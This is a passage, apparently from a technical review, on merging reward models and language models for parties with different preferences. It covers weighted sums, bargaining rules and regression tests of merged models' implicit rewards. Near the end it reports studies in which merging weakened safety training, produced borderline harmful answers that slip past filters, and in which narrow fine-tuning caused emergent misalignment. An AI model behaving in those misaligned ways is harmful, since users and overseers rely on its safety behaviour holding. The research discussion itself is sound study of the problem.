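The agreement makes brevity four times as important as warnings, but averaging the weights makes it 16 times as important. For example, an answer might gain 6 points on warnings and lose 1 on brevity. Under the agreement, the gain is worth 1.2 and the loss 0.8, so the merged agent should accept the answer. With averaged weights, the gain is worth 0.24 and the loss 0.64, so the agent rejects it.

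Coefficients of two thirds and one third would restore the ratio of four to one, because their squares are 0.44 and 0.11. But both private concerns would still count for too little against accuracy, and no pair of coefficients can fix that. The merger favours whatever the parties already agreed on, even when they have equal weight.

Averaging the weights preserves some disagreements. If both models detect jokes, but one rewards them and the other penalises them equally, the models differ only in ω, and averaging their weights gives the same result as averaging their scores. The minority loses out on features that the majority's model doesn't detect.

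Averaging can also preserve a minority's preferences if all the runs train on a shared dataset that includes its comparisons. Randomly swapped labels have no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising examples, and separate runs memorise different ones. A group with consistent tastes does produce a pattern, which every run may learn at a strength that depends on the group's share of the data. Averaging the runs would then leave that pattern intact. So WARM's results do not imply that averaging erases minority views in general, though it may do so when each group trains a separate model.

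Ramé and colleagues suggest this extension, combining reward models trained on data from different groups of labellers, weighted unequally to produce personalised policies. They also suggest that averaging would protect privacy by reducing memorisation of private preferences. These two benefits conflict for a party to a merger, because it wants the merged model to keep its private preferences. *WARM* contains no experiment with different groups of labellers.

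Parties who want the agreed sum of their rewards can average the reward models' scores. They have to run both reward models only during training, because the finished policy is one network however they merge the rewards.

Another solution is to fix the features in advance. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes each annotator's reward as a weighted sum of a few basis rewards that all annotators share:

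r_n = w_n1v₁ + … + w_nKv_K.

Averaging two annotators' *w* values gives exactly the average of their scores, since the basis rewards *v* stay the same. The weights can also be negative, so one annotator can penalise what another rewards. But the basis has to include what the minority cares about. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that no weighting can recover a perspective missing from the components.

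### Reward models for different values

Some later work on merging reward models adds skills instead of combining the conflicting values of different parties. *DogeRM* (2024) merges a general reward model with a language model trained for mathematics or code, so that it judges answers in those subjects better. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) merges a reward model for text with a model that can read images.

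The value models in *Merge and Guide* come closer, because each predicts a different reward. Xie and colleagues compared averaging the models' weights with summing their scores on three pairs of objectives.

| Objectives | Averaged weights compared with summed scores |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | Nearly identical fronts |
| Helpfulness, humour | Summed scores slightly better for one type of value model, about equal for the other |
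| Faithfulness, summary quality | Averaged weights better for one type of value model |

The averaged reward models responded to changes in the preference weights at least as reliably as the summed scores did. Xie and colleagues suspect that a single network balances the objectives more smoothly than separate networks whose signals may conflict.

These results show that the loss predicted by the two-layer model need not be large in practice, but they would not reveal every loss. Xie and colleagues need the averaged model only to rank answers in a similar order, and they tune how strongly the value model steers the text. If averaging halved the influence of both objectives, stronger steering could make up for it. Their objectives are also broad qualities that reward models score on every prompt. A small group's concern that matters on one prompt in fifty could disappear without much effect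 on the front.

The parties could also pool their comparisons and train one reward model on all of them. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) compared such joint models with specialists for helpfulness and harmlessness. The study trained 54 small reward models from six base models, with three random seeds each. When at least one specialist made the right judgement, the joint model also did so about 57% of the time on helpfulness tests and 62% of the time on harmlessness tests.

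These percentages set a high standard, because when two specialists disagree about a pair of answers, one of them is always right. The accuracy figures are more informative.

| Helpfulness test | Harmless specialist | Helpful specialist | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, easy pairs | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| Focus | 37.3% | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| LLMBar, hand-written traps | 65.5% | 20.7% | 20.9% |

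On these three tests, the joint model trained on the pooled data behaves almost exactly like the helpful specialist, rather than like an even compromise between the two specialists. This works well on ordinary questions, but on LLMBar's trap answers, which look helpful but aren't, the joint model loses nearly all of the harmless specialist's advantage.

Tanwar and Atanasova also found that nearly half of the neurons most active for each objective were common to both. When they copied the activations of these shared neurons into the joint model, those from the helpful specialist pushed its judgements one way and those from the harmless specialist pushed them the other. They did not average any weights, but the finding fits poorly with the two-layer account, which assumes that different concerns occupy separate features. If two models use the same neurons for incompatible purposes, averaging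 could distort both concerns as well as weaken them.

The question of minorities arises most directly in federated learning, where each data owner trains a copy of a model privately and a server averages the copies' weights. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) applies this to reward models. Its method sorts the owners into groups, averages the weights within each group in proportion to each owner's amount of data, and then averages the groups equally. A group with 100 comparisons has as much influence as one with 900, rather than a tenth of the total. Training repeats this over many rounds, which should also limit the loss of private features because the copies keep restarting from a common model.

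Each owner then fine-tunes the averaged reward model on its own preferences. This could restore a small group's preferences even if averaging had erased them, so good results afterward would not show that those preferences survived the averaging. A direct test would evaluate the averaged model before this fine-tuning, on pairs where the groups disagree, and compare it with an average of the groups' scores weighted by the same shares.

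Averaging reward scores preserves each group's agreed share, but it does not guarantee that a minority does well. *APPA* (2026) combines groups' reward scores, not model weights, and reports that simple averaging tends to favour majorities. Adjusting the shares during training, based on how well the policy had served each group so far, improved the result for the worst-off group by up to 28% on multiple-choice questions. In that case, the weighted sum had been computed correctly, and the small group did badly because of the shares used.

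## Which compromises can a weighted sum not express?

Adjusting the shares helped the worst-off group in *APPA*, but some agreements can't be expressed by any choice of shares. Two parties may want a compromise that a maximiser of a weighted sum never prefers, however well the merger works.

### Dividing a cake

Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and they merge into an agent that maximises μ times Alice's share plus 1 − μ times Bob's. Most people would cut the cake in half, but no value of μ makes the agent prefer that. If μ is above one half, Alice gets the whole cake, and if it is below, Bob does. At exactly one half, every division is equally good, so if delivery to Bob costs a penny less, he gets everything. Each party then has a reason to appear slightly cheaper to serve, and whoever gets no cake has a reason to break the agreement.

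The merged language models in earlier sections rarely jumped like this, partly because of the KL penalty. Suppose that the cake can't be cut, that the reference model gives it to either party with equal probability, and that each party's reward is 1 for getting it and 0 otherwise. The ideal policy then gives Alice the cake with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(2μ − 1)/β)).

| Preference weight on Alice | No penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
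|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | anything | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

With the penalty, Alice's chance rises gradually instead of jumping. It goes from 10% to 90% over a range of preference weights about 2.2β wide, so the rise is nearly a jump when the penalty is weak.

Equal weights give back the reference model, as they do when the rewards are exactly opposite. If that model gave Alice the cake 90% of the time, the equally weighted merger would too, although neither party agreed to that. So a compromise that looks balanced may just come from the reference model.

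Merged models can change gradually even without the penalty, as the coding models of Zheng and colleagues did. A network's outputs change continuously with its weights, whatever its training objective. Averaging over many prompts can also hide jumps. If the rewards trade off at a different rate on each prompt, a pure maximiser switches from favouring one reward to favouring the other on one prompt after another, so its average scores change gradually.

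### Dents in the front

The cake gives a straight Pareto front, but other fronts have dents. Suppose plan A is worth 1 to Alice and 0 to Bob, plan B is worth 0 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and plan C is worth 0.4 to each. In a plot of Bob's utility against Alice's, C lies slightly below the straight line between A and B. C is still on the front, since neither A nor B is better for both parties.

C scores 0.4 whatever the preference weights are, while the better of A and B scores at least 0.5. A straight line angled to match the weights and moved in from the upper right therefore always touches A or B before it reaches C.

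A coin toss between A and B gives each party an expected utility of 0.5, which is better for both than C. If the agent may randomise, as Critch's machine could, and the parties care only about expected utility, the coin toss fills the dent and C is no longer on the front. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions, the expected rewards achievable with randomised policies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. Weighted sums with positive weights therefore reach every Pareto-optimal policy. If policies must be deterministic, some Pareto-optimal policies are not optimal for any weights. *Panacea* (2024) extends the positive result to the usual ways of fine-tuning language models, under assumptions that it calls practical.

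Language models normally sample their answers, so dents in expected reward should seldom matter. But the developer may care about more than expected reward. A model that refuses half of all medical questions and answers the rest recklessly might average higher on both safety and helpfulness than one that answers every question with moderate care. Many developers would still want the second model, which corresponds to plan C.

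Flat faces of the Pareto front cause a different problem. Qiu and colleagues give an example with two actions, one worth 0.2 and 0.8 to the two objectives and the other worth 0.8 and 0.2. Every mixture of the two is Pareto optimal, but at equal weights they all tie, and at any other weights one of the pure actions wins. Equal weights therefore make every mixture optimal, but no choice of weights makes one particular mixture the only best option.

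It is less clear how often real fronts have dents. Weighted sums poorly approximated the strongly dented fronts in *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which optimises the software around language-model agents, found hardly any front. In one of its searches, two candidates were on the front early on, and by the last generation a single candidate was best on both objectives.

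### Four other rules

Let u₁ and u₂ be the parties' expected utilities. The Nash bargaining solution maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are what the parties would get without a deal. Maximin maximises the smaller of u₁ and u₂. Tchebycheff scalarisation starts from the best that each party could get on its own, z₁ and z₂, and minimises the larger of the weighted shortfalls

μ₁(z₁ − u₁) and μ₂(z₂ − u₂).

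*Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) treats this rule and the weighted sum as the two extremes of one family of rules, with a single parameter that controls how much the largest shortfall dominates the others.

With equal weights and no fallback, all three rules split the cake equally between Alice and Bob. If Alice could get a fifth of it without a deal, the Nash solution would give her 60%. Tchebycheff scalarisation gives her 60% if her preference weight is 0.6, so on this Pareto front her share equals the weight written in the contract.

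The fourth rule bends each reward before adding. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, replace a reward r with

log(r − t + 1) if r is above a threshold t, and k(r − t) if it is not.

This version uses the settings they found best. A penalty factor k above 1 increases the penalty for falling short of the threshold, and the logarithm makes each further gain above it count for less. The shape comes from economists' utility functions, in which the first piece of bread matters far more than the hundredth.

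*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses an example in which the rules give different results. One party's utility is x and the other's is √(1 − x), as if Alice valued cake linearly and Bob had diminishing returns. The table adds the equal-weighted sum and the threshold rule, with t = 0.6 and k = 2 for both parties.

| Rule | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Weight on Alice that makes a weighted sum agree |
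|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weighted sum | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Nash product, no fallback | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.464 |
| Threshold rule | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.455 |
| Maximin | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.447 |
| Tchebycheff, equal weights | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.447 |

This front curves outwards, so a weighted sum can reach each of these compromises with the right weight. The rules differ from a fixed weighted sum in how they respond when the options or the units change. Halving all of Bob's utilities, which only changes their units, raises Alice's share of the cake from 75% to 94% under the equal-weighted sum. Under maximin, her share falls from 62% to 39%, because Bob now looks badly off. Under the Nash product, it stays at 67%.

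*S2T-RLHF* (2026) notes that scale invariance is one of the axioms that characterise the Nash solution. This removes the problem of arbitrary units that weighted sums have, but the parties must agree on a fallback instead. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* observes that designers usually leave the fallback implicit. Each party also has a reason to manipulate it, since a better fallback gets that party a better deal. In a rewarded soup, the fallback might be the reference model's scores or what each party could do with its own parent model, and these could lead to quite different bargains.

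### Uses in merging and decoding

The least compute-intensive way to use any of these rules in a soup is to pick the merge with the largest product or the highest minimum, but this limits the choice to the available merges.

Chen and Kwok (2024), in *Pareto Merging*, build Tchebycheff scalarisation into the merging itself. The larger of two shortfalls has a kink where they are equal, which makes the rule slow to optimise. According to the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), cutting the error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many steps. Chen and Kwok therefore use a smooth version,

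ρ · log(Σ exp(μ_i(shortfall of i)/ρ)),

which approaches the largest weighted shortfall as ρ shrinks. They merge image classifiers trained for different tasks, then train a small correction that depends on the user's preference weights and adds about 0.5% to the number of parameters.

The correction raised average accuracy over eight tasks from 80.1% to 84.9% at equal preferences when it learned from unlabelled images. Without data, it raised accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.2%. The gain seems to come more from the data and the extra parameters than from the Tchebycheff rule, though the main ablations vary the correction's size and form, not the rule. In the version without data, each task's objective is the squared distance in weight space to a scaled copy of that task's specialist. Chen and Kwok show that minimising a weighted sum of these distances gives a rewarded soup, for one choice of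 scale. These objectives produce no dents, so a weighted sum can reach every compromise.

Researchers have applied the Nash product mostly to gradients. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022) treats each training step as a bargain in which objective i gains about g_i · Δ from a change Δ in the weights. The change of a given size that maximizes the Nash product is a weighted sum of the gradients, Σα_i g_i, and it gives objective i a gain of 1/α_i.

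In the earlier example of interference, where the gradients have lengths 1 and 3 and are at an angle of 120 degrees, an equal-weighted step lowered the first reward. With the bargaining weights of 1.41 and 0.47, the first reward rises by 0.71 and the second by 2.12 (before scaling by the step size). *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) adapts this procedure to reinforcement learning for language models. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) applies it to merging, using each expert's weight changes in place of a gradient. Those experts are parts of one network, so this is not yet a merger of parties with different goals.

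Maximin has been easier to test in decoding. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* trains one value model per objective. The system samples 16 possible continuations of 16 tokens each, and then looks for the weights w that minimise

log E_ref[exp((w₁V₁ + w₂V₂)/β)],

where V₁ and V₂ are the predicted rewards and the average runs over the reference model's continuations. These weights lean towards whichever objective is doing worse. The system keeps the continuation with the highest weighted value and repeats the procedure. It is still maximising a weighted sum, but with new weights for every block of text. A small β puts nearly all the weight on one objective, and a large β keeps the weights nearly equal.

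In tests on Gemma-2-2B, GPT-4o judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The method had a worst-case win rate of 59.1% against the reference model, compared with 57.6% for the same kind of decoding with equal weights and 54.6% for joint training. The 1.5-point lead over equal weights is small for 1,024 prompts. Both the method and decoding with equal weights had better worst-case rewards than rewarded soups and multi-objective decoding, so maximin can't explain all of the improvement.

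Finding the weights added less than 5% to the running time, although this kind of decoding is already about ten times slower than normal use of the model. A single network fine-tuned on the method's answers ran at normal speed and scored 57.9%. Which objective counts as worst off also depends on how each reward is scaled. If one reward model gives systematically lower scores than another, maximin will keep prioritizing that objective even when the answers already serve it well.

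Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested their threshold rule in joint training, not in merging or decoding. They trained Gemma 2B on a helpfulness reward plus a transformed harmlessness reward, and compared it with a model trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. A larger Gemma model judged the answers. Excluding ties, the model trained with the transformed reward won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons.

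The penalty below the threshold mattered more than the logarithm above it. With k reduced to 1, the model avoided answering much more often and became far less helpful. The experiments did not include a plain sum with more weight on harmlessness, which might have achieved some of the same gain.

The threshold rule should combine easily with merging. A developer could train the harmlessness parent on the transformed reward, then multiply the parents' probabilities as Shi and colleagues do. In the ideal case, the result would be optimal for the sum that includes the transformed reward. Merging the original parents could not produce this result, because their product contains only the untransformed rewards.

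### Weights that depend on the prompt

Two parties might agree that safety should count for 90% on medical questions and 10% on cooking questions. A single global merging coefficient can't express this, because it applies the same mixture to both kinds of question. Even *Towards Efficient Pareto Set Approximation via Mixture of Experts Based Model Fusion* (2024), which sets separate coefficients for different modules of a network, derives them from the user's preferences and not from the question.

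*Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small adapter that takes a prompt and outputs a weight for each reward. To create the training targets, several reward models score answers that people preferred to an alternative, and a softmax turns each answer's scores into target weights, so the reward with the highest score gets the most weight. Joint training then uses the adapter's weights for each prompt.

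The target is questionable. Almost any answer about cake recipes is harmless, so harmlessness can score high and receive a large weight even though it makes no difference there. Adding a positive constant to one reward model's scores also raises its weight on every prompt, although it doesn't change how answers compare.

Liu and colleagues prove that fixed weights leave a loss at least proportional to the average squared distance between them and the right weights for each prompt. This result fits the medical and cooking example. They also claim that the adapter's loss shrinks to zero with enough data, but their theorem, as printed, gives only a lower bound on this loss too, so it doesn't prove that the adapter's loss is smaller than the loss from fixed weights.

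The experiments are more persuasive. On Qwen-2.5-7B with four objectives, replacing equal weights with the adapter's raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 41.4% to 47.3%, and on Arena-Hard from 44.2% to 63.5%. (The baseline was weak on Arena-Hard, where plain supervised training reached 48.5%.)

They also compared several methods at equal preference weights for the assistant rewards.

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
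|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | −0.11 | 0.93 |
| Joint training | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| One model given desired scores in its prompt | 0.34 | 2.00 |
| One model given weights in its prompt, trained with the adapter | 0.57 | 2.10 |

Most of the helpfulness gain over the soup comes from putting the preferences in the prompt, which the third method does without an adapter. Comparing the last two rows shows more clearly what the adapter adds.

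Multi-objective decoding could use such weights directly, but a soup would need a new merge for each set of weights, or at least a few merges made in advance and a way to choose between them.

### Harsanyi's side of the argument

An agent that maximises the Nash product or the lowest expected utility violates the independence axiom of expected-utility theory. The axiom implies that an agent indifferent between two prospects is also indifferent between either of them and a coin toss between them. Suppose again that the cake can't be cut. With no fallback, the Nash product is 0 whether Alice or Bob gets the cake, so the agent is indifferent between those outcomes. But a coin toss gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, for a product of 0.25, so the agent strictly prefers the toss.

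If the coin comes up heads, giving Alice the cake is now worth 0, while another toss is worth 0.25. An agent that reconsiders at this point will toss again after every toss, so nobody will ever get the cake. It can avoid this by sticking to the plan it made before the first toss, or by counting the chance that Bob has already had. Either way, its choice depends on what might have happened as well as on what can still happen.

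Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, held that policy decisions must follow the axioms of rational choice under risk. In the subtitle of *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, Harsanyi (1974) asked whether welfare economists "have a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". He advised anyone who found the weighted sum too unequal to keep the axioms and give up the premise that only individuals' preferences count. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, notes that Sen and others objected to using the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. But two merging agents don't need it as a moral argument; they only need a reason to want an agent that makes consistent choices.

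The threshold rule and prompt-dependent weights both avoid this problem. The threshold rule transforms the reward for each answer before taking the average, so its result is an ordinary weighted sum of two new utility functions. Prompt-dependent weights also produce new utility functions. Multiplying a party's reward by 0.9 on medical questions and 0.1 on cooking questions gives another reward, which may describe what the party wants more accurately than the original.

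The parties can also use the Nash product once, before they merge, to choose a plan. On a curved front, the chosen plan implies weights, and the merged agent can maximise that weighted sum from then on. On a straight front, all the plans tie under the implied weights, so the contract must also specify how to divide the cake or when to toss a coin. An expected-utility maximiser would carry out that clause because it is indifferent, but a small bribe could make it deviate.

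Policies trained with a KL penalty depart from Harsanyi's premises. If the reference model gives Alice and Bob equal chances, always choosing Alice incurs a penalty of about 0.69β, while an even toss incurs none. At equal preference weights, the even toss is therefore strictly optimal, because of the penalty rather than fairness. If the reference model favoured Alice by nine to one, the ideal policy would choose her 90% of the time.

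## Does a merged model choose as one agent with combined preferences?

A merged model can earn the same average rewards as a maximiser of the weighted sum and still choose differently on many prompts, as McClendon's task-by-task counts suggest. Averages can also hide differences in misbehaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in what they did wrong. The choice test therefore has to measure how a merged model ranks individual responses.

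### Every policy maximises something

Asking whether the merged model maximises *some* utility function gets nowhere, because any policy that gives every response some probability is optimal for its implicit reward,

r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt. This is as true of a broken merge that mostly repeats one word as it is of a good compromise.

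*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) applies the formula to two base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Neither company started from the other's model, but one model can still be described as the other fine-tuned on an implicit reward. That reward was informative because it had the same value biases as reward models built on Llama and Gemma. So an implicit reward can be informative even though its existence is trivial. The important question for a merged model is whether its implicit reward is the weighted sum of its parents' implicit rewards.

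### A direct test

A researcher could check this by collecting many responses to each prompt and computing their probabilities under the reference model, both parents and the merged model. Networks can score any text, so this requires no training and no reward models. The next step is to fit

r̂_merged = a₁r̂₁ + a₂r̂₂ + c(x) + residual.

If the residual is zero and a₁ and a₂ are the same on every prompt, the merged model chooses as one agent with the utility function a₁r̂₁ + a₂r̂₂. The ratio of a₁ to a₂ gives the parties' effective shares, which they can compare with the shares they agreed on. The sum of a₁ and a₂ measures how strongly the merged model pursues the combined goal. For example, coefficients of 0.3 and 0.3 describe an even merger, as if the developer had trained the model with a higher penalty of β/0.6 instead of β.

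The earlier example with responses A, B and C shows how different kinds of merged model would look. C is the compromise that both parties like, and β = 1 except in the third row.

| Merged model | A | B | C | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise (equal-weighted product) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lottery between the parents | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Lottery between parents trained at β = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
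| Switching by topic: a cooking prompt | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| Switching by topic: a medical prompt | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 |

At β = 1, the lottery looks like a very weak compromise, with coefficients that balance the parties correctly but are close to zero. At β = 0.1, both coefficients are negative. The lottery almost never picks C, the response with the highest total reward, so it ranks these three responses as an agent working against both parties would.

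For the model that switches by topic, a pair of coefficients fits perfectly on each prompt, but the pair differs between prompts. Fitting a single pair to both prompts together would give two coefficients of 0.5, the same as for the compromise, but would explain only 8% of the variation, compared with 100% for the compromise. The parties could still want switching if they had agreed on different weights for different topics.

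Three responses can never leave a residual, because two coefficients and a constant are enough to fit three numbers. Suppose there is a fourth response, D, which is worth 0 to both parties. At β = 1, the lottery's coefficients are now 0.55 each, close to those of the compromise, but 11% of the variation remains unexplained. The lottery rates A and B too high and C too low for a weighted sum. Its implicit reward is

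β log(½ exp(r̂₁/β) + ½ exp(r̂₂/β)),

which is a soft version of the larger of the two. A response that one party loves therefore counts for nearly as much as a response that both like. If real soups behaved like lotteries, the residual would be negative on good compromises.

### Practical difficulties

A regression on whole answers can give a different result from a regression on next tokens. In the two-token example from Kurennoy and colleagues, a regression on next tokens fits the token-by-token rule perfectly, with coefficients of 0.5. But if the reference model gives all four complete answers equal probability, a regression on those answers explains none of the variation. The next-token regression tests whether a soup matches multi-objective decoding, and the whole-answer regression tests whether it plans as one agent.

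Very improbable responses are another problem, because a tiny difference in probability can make a large difference in its logarithm. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports that improbable tokens made raw log-ratios hard to use, so it gives more weight to tokens that the models are likely to produce. The regression would need to give each response the same weight for every model, because weights that differed between models could make a perfect merger look imperfect.

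A merged model may also have lost some skill. *Why Steering Works* (2026) separates a model's preference for a concept from its ability to write a coherent and relevant answer, which the paper calls "utility", and notes that pushing the preference too far can damage that ability. To measure preference separately from skill, a researcher could compare the probabilities the model gives to two well-written responses, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. A general loss of skill should lower both probabilities, so most of its effect would cancel in the comparison.

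No real network would leave a residual of exactly zero. Running the same regression on a jointly trained model would show how much residual to expect from imperfect training alone.

### The nearest experiments

No study appears to have run this regression on the implicit rewards of a merged model. Xie and colleagues came closest in *Merge and Guide*. As one kind of value model, they used the log-ratio of a trained policy to the reference model, which is the policy's implicit reward divided by β. They steered text separately with the two sides of the regression, the log-ratio of a merged policy and the weighted sum of the parents' log-ratios. They expected both to rank responses similarly, perhaps on different scales, but compared only the average rewards of the steered text.

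Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, made the comparison input by input, though for tasks instead of rewards. They fine-tuned networks from a common starting point on different tasks, merged them in pairs, and ran each test example through both parents and the merged network. At every layer, they compared the merged network's internal features with the weighted average of the parents' features. The two pointed in nearly the same direction at coefficients of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and had about the same length at 0.5. With small image networks, longer pretraining improved the match, while the similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks hardly mattered.

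*SyMerge* (2024) reports a similar result for an image model trained to recognise scenes and merged with each of seven others. The match stayed close even in equal-weight merges, where the error from curvature should be largest.

These comparisons are easier to pass than they seem, because they don't subtract the reference model's output. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the two parents' outputs by equal small amounts in unrelated directions, and that merging removes both changes, leaving just the reference model. The merge's distance from the parents' average, measured as one minus the cosine of the angle, is still only about a quarter of the parents' distance from each other. A merge therefore supports linearity only if it matches the average much more closely than this. The implicit reward avoids the problem because it is computed from the difference between each model and the reference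 model.

An older comparison, *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), used only accuracy. It found that the accuracy of an equal merge closely follows the accuracy obtained by averaging the parents' logits. But two models can be equally accurate and make their mistakes on different inputs.

### Asking merged models what they prefer

Researchers can also infer utilities from a model's choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) give a language model pairs of outcomes, ask which it prefers, and fit a utility function to its answers. Their framework also covers gambles, so researchers can check whether a model satisfies expected-utility theory, one of Harsanyi's premises.

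Nobody seems to have applied this method to a merged model and its parents, although it would test both of Harsanyi's premises. The unanimity premise, that the merged model should prefer whatever both parents prefer, is easier to check because it doesn't depend on the units of utility. A lottery between the parents would also pass this check, but when they disagreed, it would choose each parent's favourite half the time, even if one parent's preference was very weak. A maximiser of the weighted sum would instead choose the favourite of the parent with the stronger weighted preference.

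*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses elicited preferences to build a merge instead of testing one. It infers how much weight a simulated user, or persona, gives each of several rewards from the persona's choices between pairs of answers. It puts the rewards on a common scale and then sets the merging coefficients equal to the inferred weights. A partial choice test would give the finished merge new pairs and check whether it agrees with the persona.

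Later work gives reasons for caution about the elicited utilities themselves:

- *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between a model's measured utilities and its behaviour. It cites earlier work in which preferences predicted a model's advice on donations and its refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well it did tasks.
- *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete. A direction in the models' internal activity predicted the choices, and steering along it changed them. But the direction's response to tasks could reverse when the model took on an evil persona. A merged model might therefore combine its parents' preferences properly in one persona and not in another.
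- *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varies one option by degrees while keeping the other fixed. If the varied option gets steadily better, a coherent agent should switch to it once and stay there. A merged model that sided with a different parent at each step might switch back and forth.

### Merged personalities

Merges of models with different personalities offer some evidence on whether coefficients control behaviour. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for the high end and one for the low end of each "Big Five" personality trait, using 10,000 example dialogues per copy. They then added the resulting task vectors to the original model at different strengths, interviewed it with a 44-item personality questionnaire, and had a GPT model score the answers from 1 to 5.

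With one vector at a time, the correlation between its coefficient and the trait score from a personality interview was above 0.9. With five vectors at once, one for each trait, the average correlation fell to 0.58, or 0.65 with DARE, a method used to reduce overlap between them. The coefficients predicted writing style much less well. When the merged models wrote a 300-word description of themselves, the correlations with word choice were only 0.18 and 0.30.

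The drop from 0.9 to 0.58 may overstate the interference. Vectors used alone had coefficients of up to 2, but those in combined models only went up to 0.4, because larger totals hurt the model's ability to follow instructions. A narrower range tends to lower a correlation even if each vector works just as well. Every trait in a combined model had the same coefficient, so the experiment can't show whether doubling a trait's coefficient relative to the others would double its influence.

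Sun and colleagues also subtracted each vector from the original model. If a vector contained only its trait, subtracting a low-trait vector would raise the model's score on that trait.

| Trait | Original model | High-trait vector subtracted | Low-trait vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
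| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Sun and colleagues write that the score rose, but in their table it fell for all five traits, probably because all ten copies also learned to talk like a person with feelings. They found that the vectors overlap considerably, and that after subtraction the model gave answers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings." In the regression's terms, each parent's implicit reward contains its trait plus a large shared habit of sounding human, and merging the parents merges that habit too.

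Some of the effects carried over to inputs unlike the training dialogues. Sun and colleagues added the vectors to a model that can read images, and ten human judges compared its reactions to photographs. The high-trait versions generally reacted more favourably to photographs liked by people who scored high on the same trait. This is some evidence that merged preferences can carry over to new inputs, but each merge added only one trait to a model with another skill, so none of them combined conflicting preferences.

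### Merges with safety-trained models

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base models, using coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9. As the base model's share rose, scores on a test of toxic text fell, then levelled off at about the base model's score, around 43–60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%. Merging therefore weakened the safety training without revealing new dangerous knowledge.

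The paper also argues that any such merge is inherently at least as safe as the base model. That doesn't follow, because a merged model can score worse than both of its parents, as happened with the running cheetahs. The claim may well be true for these models, but only tests of the merges can show it.

*AlignMerge* (2025) describes a subtler failure. Some plain merges with a safety-trained parent gave borderline answers to harmful prompts. The answers were not toxic enough to trigger a filter, but they had clearly drifted from how the safety parent would answer. Some drift is expected in a compromise with the other parent's preferences. To tell a fair compromise from a failure, one would have to compare the answers with those of a model trained on the weighted sum, or run the regression.

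### Side effects on new inputs

A parent model can learn things its trainers never meant to teach. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. Researchers dispute how common this is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, usually after the model had mastered its task. Stopping training early avoided it in most cases while keeping more than 90% of task performance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends heavily on minor details of the training data and may partly be an artefact.

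*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) examines what happens to such side effects when developers merge the models, comparing the skills each set of adapters was trained for with abilities that appear only on other kinds of input. Merging methods designed to reduce interference did the most damage to both, and damaged the untrained abilities somewhat more than the trained skills. This suggests that a parent's coefficient in the regression may be smaller on unfamiliar prompts than on its training prompts. The parties could then get the agreed balance in testing but a different one in use, especially if one parent's influence shrinks more than the other's.

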